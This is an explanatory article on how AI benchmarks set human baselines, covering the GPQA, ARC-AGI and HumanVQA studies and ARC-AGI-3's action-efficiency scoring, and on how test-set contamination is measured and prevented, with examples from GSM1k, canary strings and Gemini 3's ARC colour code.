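A benchmark with sound tasks and a reliable grader can rank AI systems, but comparing them with people requires testing people too. The human baseline depends heavily on how that test is run, and most benchmark designers disclose little about it. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce benchmarks made of questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those left out the number of participants. One report stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues add that the undocumented studies may still have been careful. But nobody can repeat them or tell what a model must do to match their participants.

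### Whom to recruit

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a US high-school diploma. They want the sample to cover the full range of human ability. They set the educational minimum because real work draws on knowledge that people usually get from schooling and fully develop only as adults. Participants would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and outside tools.

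A control group of ordinary adults works for tasks that most adults can at least attempt. On specialist questions, such a group scores near chance, however good or bad the questions are. The crowd workers who took MMLU got 34.5%, less than ten points above guessing, which mostly shows that few people have studied virology or company law. Testing specialists can show whether the questions have right answers. Specialists are also the people a hospital or law firm would otherwise hire, so a buyer will care more about their score than about the average adult's. But nobody is an expert in all 57 of MMLU's subjects, so an expert baseline on a broad test combines the scores of specialists who each answer only the questions in their own field. A single system that scores below this baseline may still know far more than any one of them.

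Three benchmarks got their expert figures in different ways. MMLU's designers used existing exam results in their estimate instead of testing experts themselves. They took the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Using existing results is free, but the candidates answered different questions after months of revision, and the estimate cannot show which MMLU questions people find hard.

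BIG-bench reports the average and best scores of a team of expert raters who worked through the tasks, using internet search and any other resource they liked. On BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks on which early language models had not beaten the average rater, the average rater scored 67.7% and the best 94.4%. The best rater can be a different person on each task, so no individual may have come near 94% overall.

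GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues published in 2023. They tested two groups on the same questions. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. This is the most informative of the three designs because the gap between the groups is evidence that the questions require expertise that a search engine does not replace.

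Rein and colleagues also used these answers to pick out GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts tended to get right and the others tended to get wrong. The experts scored about 81% on Diamond, but that figure is inflated because the questions were selected partly for the experts' correct answers. When OpenAI gave the same questions to a new group of people with doctorates in 2024, they scored about 70%. Designers who choose items by how a group performs on them, including ARC's designers, need a fresh group for the baseline.

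### How many people

A study can have many participants overall but few for each item. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,729 crowd workers across all 800 public puzzles of the first ARC. Each person usually got five puzzles, so about ten or twelve people tried each one. That is enough for a fairly precise average over the whole test but gives only a rough estimate for any single puzzle.

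Suppose that 5 out of 10 people solve a puzzle. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of people who solved the puzzle, $n$ is the number who tried and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p = 0.5$ and $n = 10$ it runs from about 24% to 76%. The puzzle could be one that three quarters of people can solve or one that defeats three quarters of them. With 50 solvers out of 100 the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%.

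Extreme percentiles need even larger samples. Burnell and colleagues would like to know whether a system reaches the 99th percentile in every faculty, but only about one person in a sample of 100 scores above that level. They considered a stronger test, in which the system must match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around that top score is hard to quantify.

### Pay, time and tools

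Whether a model scores higher than people can depend on how the people were tested. Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about 960 images from ten benchmarks. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and were given the question either both before and after the image or only after it. Online participants answered 66.9% of questions correctly in the hardest condition, with 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, and 81.0% in the easiest, with unlimited time and the question beforehand as well. On one benchmark, RealWorldQA, the gap between the hardest and easiest conditions was 24 points. Of the 20 models given the same questions, 13 beat people in the hardest condition and only 6 beat people in the easiest.

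Kang and colleagues recommend giving the question first and setting no time limit, because that best matches how models take these tests. Even under these conditions, their participants did not match every published human score. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the new study got at most 60.6% on a sample of its items. They could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. When Kang and colleagues restored the original answer options to questions they had cut down to two options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, partly because guesses were less likely to be correct.

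Pay affects who stays and how hard they try. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10 for the session regardless of their results, plus a possible $1 bonus for one randomly chosen puzzle. On the evaluation set, the harder half of the puzzles, 242 of 946 participants left before finishing. If those who found the puzzles hardest were most likely to leave, the average of the remaining answers is too high. LeGris and colleagues therefore recalculated their average of 64.2%, which fell to 55.9% when they counted the missing attempts as failures and rose to 68.9% when they counted them as successes. They consider both extremes unrealistic, but reporting the range is more useful than excluding dropouts without saying so.

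*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but its guidance on human baselines is not specific to those fields. Under the standard, a developer who gives a human baseline should state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's.

### First attempts and practised ones

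People who have spent months revising for a medical licensing exam are a fair comparison for a model trained on medical textbooks, but a benchmark of learning needs people who have not seen the task. When ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, it compared only a player's first run with a system's first run, since later runs also measure memory. The human data came from people who had logged in to play online, and some of them might have played anonymously before, so ARC Prize decided not to use those runs for standardised scores and planned a controlled study.

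For puzzles with a single answer, designers also have to decide how many tries people get. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, participants learned after each try whether it was right. They solved 47.8% of the puzzles in ARC's evaluation set on the first try, 60.2% within two tries and 64.2% within three. AI systems get two tries at each ARC puzzle, so their scores should be compared with the 60.2% figure.

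### Which statistic becomes the baseline

Suppose five people take the same ten tasks and solve 9, 8, 5, 4 and 4 of them. Their mean score is 60%, their median is 50% and the best score is 90%. If every task was solved by at least one of them, the panel as a whole scores 100%. A system that solves seven tasks is then above "human performance" if the designers report the mean or median, and below it if they report the best score or the panel's score.

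Adding participants makes the mean and median more precise estimates for the population, but it raises the best score and the panel score. If one person in five can solve a task, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, and with twenty people it is almost 99%. LeGris and colleagues found that 790 of the 800 ARC puzzles were solved by at least one person, although the average success rate was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. The panel score is a useful check that people can solve the puzzles, but it does not measure any individual's performance.

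*STREAM (ChemBio)* uses the mean as the default statistic. A developer who uses another statistic must briefly justify it, unless the report uses the same one for the model.

### What 100% means for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The ARC series has used nearly every kind of human baseline. Two people took the private puzzles of the first version, scoring 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. Two hand-picked testers can show that a test is feasible, but not how well the general public would do. Results varied widely among the crowd workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues. On the evaluation set, 33.8% of them solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none.

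For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested 407 people in a conference room. Each participant received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. A task can have more than one test grid, and a candidate task advanced only if at least two people each solved at least one of its grids within two attempts. On average, nine or ten people tried each task. ARC Prize (2025) announced the result in *ARC-AGI-2* under the heading "Humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2".

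That heading is true in the sense that some people solved each task. It could hardly have been false, because the designers removed the tasks that did not meet the bar. It doesn't mean that anyone solved all of them, and the averages for individual attempts are much lower:

| Figure | What it counts | Tasks covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks that at least two people solved | The selected tasks |
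| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task | The selected tasks |
| 66% | Successful attempts at single test grids, pooled | The selected tasks |
| 62% | Successful attempts at single test grids, pooled | All 1,848 candidate grids, including rejected ones |
| 60% | Average of the human panel | The semi-private set of 120 tasks |

The 60% average comes from the table ARC Prize (2025) published when it launched the benchmark. It is the most relevant average because ARC Prize reports its AI scores on the same semi-private set. The 75% and 66% averages may be higher because Chollet and colleagues put the tasks that most people solved easily into the public training set. They do not give separate averages for the sets used for scoring.

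The launch table also gives the average person's score as 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2, with a note that all scores allow two attempts. But 64.2% is the three-attempt figure from LeGris and colleagues. Their two-attempt figure is 60.2%, almost the same as the ARC-AGI-2 score. These similar scores don't show that the two versions are equally difficult, because the groups differed in pay, setting and recruitment, and the in-person group had more reason to try.

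Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between participants' performance and their self-reported occupation, programming skill, mathematical background or aptitude for solving puzzles. They take this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem solving instead of learned knowledge. The result is consistent with that interpretation, but the study could also have missed a weak relationship, because the background information came from a short survey and each participant saw a different random selection of tasks.

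### The ARC-AGI-3 study

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions, so its designers needed new human data. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco. They varied in job, income, age and education, but ARC Prize did not try to match the population. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. Participants did not learn that the study was related to AI. *ARC-AGI-3* counts 486 participants, who between them tried 414 candidate games, and the finished benchmark has 135.

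Participants had one attempt at each environment. They could restart the current level but could not return to earlier ones or try the game again on another day. After 20 minutes the staff asked them to finish, and after 30 they had to stop. An attempt counted as a solve only if the player completed every level.

ARC Prize has published the recorded games for the 25 public environments. People solved the environment in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. The average of the 25 separate rates is slightly higher, at 45%, because one environment with a low success rate, `lp85`, accounts for 54 of the 342 plays. All ten players solved `r11l`, while only two of 14 solved `bp35`. Four more players completed eight of the nine levels in `bp35` but count as failures. The private environments are designed to be harder for both people and machines, so people's success rate on them is probably below 42%.

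Several features of the study affect these figures, in different directions. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned a bonus for each game they solved, so they could earn more by quickly abandoning hard games to look for easy ones. The designers noticed some people doing this and excluded their sessions. But half of all failed attempts ended within 5.9 minutes, long before the 20-minute limit, which suggests that many others also gave up early. The success rate might well have been higher if ARC Prize had paid more for persistence. On the other hand, participants played about nine games in a session, so many of their first attempts at a game came after an hour of practice at similar ones.

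The rule for including an environment is close to the one for ARC-AGI-2. About ten people try it, and at least two have to solve it. If a share $p$ of the population can solve an environment and $n$ people try it, the chance that it passes is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n - n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The two subtracted terms are the chances that nobody solves it and that exactly one person does. For $n = 10$ and $p = 0.1$ they are 0.349 and 0.387, which leaves 0.264.

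| Share of people who can solve it | Chance of passing with 10 testers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 50% | 99% |

The rule removes environments that are impossible or nearly impossible, but many that most people can't solve will still pass. It becomes more lenient as the number of testers grows, because the requirement stays at two solvers. `bp35` had 14 testers, and with that many, an environment that only 10% of people can solve would pass 42% of the time. Developers can also revise environments that fail and have them tested again.

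The rule also makes the surviving games look easier than they are, for the same reason that GPQA's experts scored too high on Diamond. A game that 10% of people can solve gets in only if at least two of its ten testers happen to succeed, so the games of this kind that get in have an average recorded success rate of 23%. How much this inflates the overall 42% depends on how many such games were among the candidates. Testing a second group of people on the finished benchmark would measure the inflation directly.

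### Scoring by number of actions

The ARC-AGI-3 score reflects how many actions a system needs as well as whether it wins. An action is one move that the game registers, and thinking between moves is free. For each level that the system completes, the scorer compares its actions with a human baseline:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a_l$ is the number of actions the system took on level $l$, $h_l$ is the human baseline for that level, and $S_l$ is the level score. An unfinished level scores zero.

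The sources differ on whether the cap applies before or after the ratio is squared. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies it before, which would allow a level score of up to 1.15², or 1.3225, but the accompanying text limits the level score to 115%. ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, squares the ratio and gives 1.15 as the maximum level score. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system for playing these games, cites the official scorer and also applies the cap after squaring, as in the version above. The difference affects only levels that a system completes with at least 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

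Later levels count for more. With $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score for an environment is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

so level 6 has six times the weight of level 1. The left-hand term stops a system from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. The total score is the average over all environments. An invented run through a six-level game shows how the parts work together:

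| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (1.44 before the cap) |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.95 and the weights to 21, so the environment score is 28%. The left-hand term caps the score at 10/21, or 48%. The system finished two thirds of the levels and took at most twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those.

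The Decoder reported that at the launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players and a level could earn at most 1.0. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the present rule to 14 April. ARC Prize gave two reasons for the change. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, so one person's lucky choice could set a baseline that others had little chance of matching. Second, under the cap of 1.0, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines.

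The new baseline is the median player among those who completed the level. If an even number finish, the scorer uses the slower of the middle two, so the baseline is the third-best player when four or five people finish. On the hardest levels, only two or three people finish, so the baseline is still the second-best player and the reform changes only the cap.

People who get stuck do not affect the baseline, but they would lower a human average, because the formula gives zero for every level they failed to finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. That is somewhat above the share of plays that ended in a solve (42%), which is plausible because players who fell short still earned credit for the levels they completed.

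### Whether the metric favours people

Critics of ARC-AGI-3 say its designers chose a metric that favours people over machines. Human performance is defined as 100%, although the average tester scores about half that. The baseline excludes people who fail, whereas a system that fails scores zero. The metric also squares the ratio of baseline actions to the player's actions, which widens the gap. A player who finishes every level but needs one and a half times as many actions as the baseline scores 44%, and one who needs twice as many scores 25%.

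Together, squaring and the cap penalise even a player who is typical overall but uneven across levels. Suppose a player's ratio of baseline to actual actions is 1.25 on half the levels and 0.8 on the other half, with all levels weighted equally. Squaring gives 1.56 and 0.64, but the cap cuts the 1.56 to 1.15, so the average is just under 90%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio because a linear score would give half credit to a system that takes twice as many actions as a person, and so would hardly distinguish efficient learning from trying everything. It gives early levels less weight because a system can sometimes win them by luck, and the cap keeps one bug or shortcut from outweighing the rest of the game. The basic idea comes from a standard measure in robot navigation, which multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest route to the route taken but does not square the ratio.

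These are good reasons for scoring efficiency and for giving later levels more weight, but a score of 100% is better read as matching people who worked the game out than as matching an ordinary person. ARC Prize describes 100% as beating every level at or above the median human efficiency. Under its current rules that description is slightly too strict, since a very efficient level can make up for a poor one. The typical tester meets neither standard, because they don't finish most of the games.

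That comparison is reasonable for judging whether a system can learn unfamiliar games as well as capable people do, but OpenAI's 48% is the relevant number for judging whether it has caught up with the average person. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, since its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% or 38.3% on the same public games, depending on the harness. But the logs are public, so anyone can redo the calculation. ARC Prize could resolve most of the dispute by publishing the average tester's score, computed with the same formula, beside the 100%.

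A less noticed difference is that systems have a limit on actions, while human players could make as many moves as they liked within a time limit. To save money, ARC Prize stops a system on any level where it has used five times the human median number of actions. Because a player has to finish each level to reach the next, a system that would explore slowly at first and then play well never reaches the levels that carry the most weight. The designers consider the effect of the limit negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%, which is right for the level itself but leaves out the lost chance to play later ones.

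Both groups got the same brief instructions and the same list of possible actions. OpenAI points out that the models were not told how they would be scored. At least some of the people tried to save moves, since *ARC-AGI-3* mentions participants who restarted a level they had already worked out in order to play it more efficiently. But the bonus of $5 per game rewarded solving games quickly, regardless of the number of moves, so the baseline may be easier to match than one set by people paid to use fewer moves. People also saw a coloured picture on a screen, while the models received each frame as text. ARC Prize regards the information as identical, and in content it is. Burnell and colleagues call for identical conditions, but that does not settle whether a grid of symbols and a picture are the same task for a person, who has spent a lifetime looking at things.

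## Finding and preventing memorised answers

The human participants in the ARC-AGI-3 study had never seen its games. A language model may already have seen a benchmark's tasks, because its training text covers much of the internet, including many benchmarks and web pages that discuss them. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

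### Three kinds of exposure

Take the MMLU question about daps, yaps and baps. A model's training data may have contained:

- the question itself, word for word, perhaps with its answer;
- a near copy, such as the same problem with other made-up units, so that anyone who can solve the copy can solve the original;
- thousands of other unit-conversion puzzles, none of them a copy of this one.

Contamination usually means only that the training data contain an exact or near copy of a test item. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has not stored the item, but it has little left to work out. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason through the next question, while the second can complete a familiar pattern.

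The effect of exact copies is easy to calculate:

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,p$$

If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the items and would solve a share $p$ of all items without having seen them, its score is $s = c + (1-c)p$. If $c$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.6, the score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.68. Memorisation inflates the score by $c(1-p)$, so for a given $c$ the inflation shrinks as the model improves. Memorising a fifth of the items adds 14 points for a model that would otherwise score 30%, but only one point for a model that would otherwise score 95%.

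The formula assumes that the memorised items are as hard as the rest. They may well be easier, since simple and popular questions get copied most. If the model would have solved 90% of the memorised items anyway, memorisation raises its score only from 60% to 62%.

### How much exposure changes a score

To measure how exact copies of a test set in the training data affect scores, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models from scratch on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the share of problems solved, but scores rose sharply at around 100 copies.

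The gains vanished when Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They also vanished when the models' output was sampled more randomly, because a long solution has many points where a randomly sampled word can depart from the memorised text. But these models had at most 344 million parameters and solved almost none of the reworded problems even without contamination. The experiment therefore isolates rote memorisation and cannot show what a capable model would learn from the same exposure.

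Larger models can learn more than the text of the questions they are trained on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model with published training data, and trained it further on copies of half the questions in a benchmark. They then tested it on both halves. The benchmarks were MuSR (reasoning about short stories), ZebraLogic (logic-grid puzzles) and MBPP (short Python tasks).

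| Benchmark | Score before | Exact copies: copied half | Exact copies: other half | Near copies: copied half | Near copies: other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions it had never seen in any form. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain spreads through the benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that it doesn't spread to related benchmarks is thin. They acknowledge that Olmo 3 scored close to chance throughout on the one related to MuSR. Near copies of MBPP raised the model's score on another programming benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning. Near copies of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped.

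The MuSR result also creates a problem for a common audit, which compares a model's accuracy on contaminated items with its accuracy on clean items from the same benchmark. If exposure to some items raises the scores on all of them, the auditor sees no gap and wrongly concludes that contamination did not affect the scores.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of duplication, with four near copies of each chosen item among 10,000 training examples. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than versions trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean version getting worse during training. The amount of duplication was estimated from MBPP because the search of Olmo 3's data had found no near copies of MuSR.

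### Searching the training data

An auditor with access to the training data can search it for the test items. The usual filter looks for identical stretches of text, such as 13 words in a row. This takes little compute and its matches are rarely wrong, but it misses paraphrases and translations. Careful developers therefore also search for near-duplicates.

An audit from October 2026 shows the steps. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, had built 1,535 tasks for training a model to work through a computer's command line. Before using them, they compared each one with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks:

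1. They converted all task descriptions to lower case and split them into tokens, here words and numbers.
2. They searched for shared runs of 13 or 14 tokens and found none.
3. They measured looser overlap. One measure, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of five-token runs that two descriptions share by the number of different runs in both together. Two descriptions with 100 runs each and ten in common would score 10/190, or about 0.05. The highest value in the audit was 0.006. A comparison of vocabulary that gives rare words more weight reached at most 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1.
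4. They searched separately for shared runs of eight mathematical symbols or words, which turned up 405 pairs, many of them probably common formulas.
5. They took the closest pairs for each benchmark, 190 in all, and had a language model read both descriptions in full. It judged whether one task was the other with new wording or new names, and classified no pair as contaminated.

This is good evidence that nobody had copied test items into the new tasks. It is weaker evidence against disguised copies, because the language model was given only 190 of almost five million possible pairs, all chosen for shared words or symbols. Zou and colleagues also checked only the task descriptions. The worked solutions came from another model, and the model they trained, Qwen3.5-27B, had already been trained before they started, so memorised answers could have come from either source. The improvement they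 report over the original Qwen model is therefore less vulnerable to memorisation than the final scores. Their rule did not count shared tools or common patterns of work as contamination, so the audit could not detect the effect of practising thousands of similar tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data by meaning. They turned the text into lists of numbers like those Islam and colleagues used to remove duplicates, retrieved the closest matches to each test item and had a language model judge them. They found near copies of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. None of the filters they reproduced, including those from several model releases, would have removed more than 6.5% of these near copies.

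Those figures depend on a broad definition of a near copy, which includes any training example that poses a more general version of the task or supplies its key idea. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which most programmers know how to write and any large collection of code contains. The 100% figure probably reflects how ordinary the MBPP tasks are more than a leak. But the same search also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in Olmo 3's training data, although the model's developers had tried to remove test items. They have since corrected this. Outsiders could find the mistake only because the data was public, and most leading companies do not publish their training data.

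### Looking for stored items in a model's answers

An auditor of a closed model has to infer from its behaviour whether it saw the test questions in training. In one popular test, the auditor shows the model a multiple-choice question, tells it the right answer, hides one of the wrong options and asks the model to fill it in. The reasoning is that nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a model that reproduces it must have seen the question before.

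In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar's *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* used MMLU to run this test and two others on six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

Reddy and Karmakar first took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and searched the web for them. They flagged a question if the top results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the 513 questions. A question's presence online does not prove that any particular model trained on it, and nine questions per subject are too few to compare subjects. Philosophy had the highest rate, six out of nine, with a 95% interval of 35% to 88%. They also state that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores, but they calculated this figure by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather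 than measuring it.

Next they had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 other questions so that each described its key terms instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Their breakdown of the same experiment by subject shows an average drop of 11.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure. Some drop would be expected even without memorisation, because a model has to work out what each description refers to before it can answer.

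In their third experiment, Reddy and Karmakar flagged a question if the model restored at least half the words of a hidden wrong option, or the exact word they had removed from the question. This caught 72.5% of the questions on average, the most striking figure from their experiments, and they regard it as strong evidence that models have memorised most of the sample. But models may have restored many of these words through ordinary command of language. Most readers could fill the gap in "Arguing that a lack of ___ proves something", and the options of one question often share half their words. Models restored a hidden option word for word, the strictest measure, only 14.2% of the time.

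Even that measure produces false positives. Islam and colleagues gave a version of the hidden-option test to three leading models, using questions that their own software had just generated. The models still restored some options, presumably because the options followed a pattern. They succeeded much more often on older public benchmarks, and this difference is better evidence of exposure than either rate alone. Auditors who use the test should therefore always run it on fresh questions too.

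DeepSeek-R1 shows what can go wrong in such audits. It never restored an option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches (76.6%) and answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely above chance. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that it stores the benchmark in a compressed, conceptual form. A simpler explanation is that their software misread its output. R1 writes long reasoning before it answers, and a long text will contain many of the right words but never match a short answer exactly.

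The hidden-option test can also miss contamination, since a model may have stored a question and its correct answer without the wrong options. Other tests avoid this problem by checking whether the model assigns unusually high probability to an item's text, but they work less well on recent models. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they become unreliable after reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. The rewards go to whole answers and do not directly make any given text more probable. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for traces of contaminated items in a model's internal layers. It reports better detection than output-based tests, but outsiders cannot use the method on closed models because they lack access to those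 layers.

### Comparing old items with fresh ones

The most direct way to measure score inflation is to write new items that match the old ones and see whether the score falls. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school word problems from 2021 on which the best models had scored above 95%. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from language models.

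The comparison is only as good as the match. The writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded those on which the two answers differed. They also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers had a similar distribution in both sets. Three checks suggest that this worked:

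- Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models that came out before GSM8k, or had too little recent data to have seen it, did about equally well on both.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. Scores fell for nearly all model sizes in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to drop further, which suggests that memorisation was one cause. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no drop. The models with large drops could still do arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

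Turning the earlier formula round gives the share of items a model would have to have memorised to explain a drop:

$$c = \frac{s - p}{1 - p}$$

where $s$ is the score on the old items and $p$ is the score on the fresh ones. A model that gets 68% on the old set and 60% on the new one would have memorised 20% of the old set. For a model that gets 95% on the new set, however, memorising half of the old one would add only 2.5 points. With sets of this size, chance alone can produce a gap of about three points at 80% accuracy, so differences that small are difficult to detect.

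Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for why the leading models did so well on GSM1k. Either their developers had filtered the data more carefully, or the models could solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They favoured the second, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. If so, the leading models may still have memorised GSM8k, but GSM1k shows that memorisation no longer affected their scores much.

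A matched set, by design, cannot detect that a model has practised on vast numbers of similar problems. GSM1k resembles GSM8k so closely that such a model will do well on both.

### Keeping items out of the training data

Detecting memorised answers comes too late to protect a benchmark whose items have already spread. Designers have four main ways to prevent memorisation, besides changing the names, numbers or answer order in old items.

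Designers can keep a test set private by publishing a few examples and withholding the rest. Zhang and colleagues committed to withholding GSM1k until three independently developed open models reached 95% or until June 2025, whichever came first. This protects the items while they are useful and lets outsiders inspect them afterwards.

**Marker strings.** In 2022, the public benchmark BIG-bench included a unique string of characters in its files, with a request that developers exclude any document containing it from their training data. Other benchmarks and some blog posts copied the idea, which works only if developers cooperate. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, GPT-4 and several Claude models could reproduce the string, and so can Gemini 3 Pro. Because the string also appears on pages that merely discuss benchmarks, Gemini's ability to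 reproduce it doesn't justify the conclusion in an earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data.

*gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* reports that Google's Dave Orr confirmed the company searches for the contents of the tests, not for the canary string. A reply to the canary post, by someone with direct knowledge of Gemini, argues that this filter is stronger because it also catches questions reposted without the string. The post objects that Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of, and that a discussion of a question may not quote it. Both points are right. The two filters miss different documents, so a developer could use both, as the person defending Google's approach would.

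A question written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, provides new problems each year, which AI developers commonly use in sets of 30. But each set is soon old enough for newer models to have trained on it. Zou and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 model on the 2024 and 2025 contests, which could have been in its training data. New questions can also closely resemble old ones. Each year's set is small, so the score of a model that solves half of it has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and one year's problems may be harder than the next year's.

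**Limits on repeated submissions.** Repeated submissions can reveal a test's answers even if its items stay secret. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who changes one answer at a time and watches the total score needs at most two extra submissions per question to find the correct answer. Repeated submissions can also raise a team's best score by chance, without any cheating. If a team submits 100 versions of a system to a test of 120 items, and each version has a true accuracy of 60% with independent errors, the best score will be about 71% on average. With ten versions, it will be about 67%. The effect is usually smaller in practice because real versions make many of the same mistakes.

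Organisers can cap the number of submissions, round the scores they report or keep a second set of tasks for the final result. The 2025 ARC Prize contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. *ARC Prize 2025* describes how the organisers used one set of 120 tasks for the leaderboard during the contest and another 120 for the final ranking, so a lucky result on the first set did not decide the prize.

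### Gemini 3 and the colour code

Private sets protected ARC's items but did not prevent extensive practice for the benchmark. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) published a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The model had received the puzzle as a grid of whole numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet ARC does display 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right about once in 90 tries.

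The line is strong evidence that ARC material was well represented in the model's training data. The public puzzles use the same colours, and ARC Prize published them for training, so the line is not evidence that private puzzles had leaked. ARC Prize could not tell whether Google had targeted the benchmark or the puzzles had come in with other data, or how much the exposure had helped.

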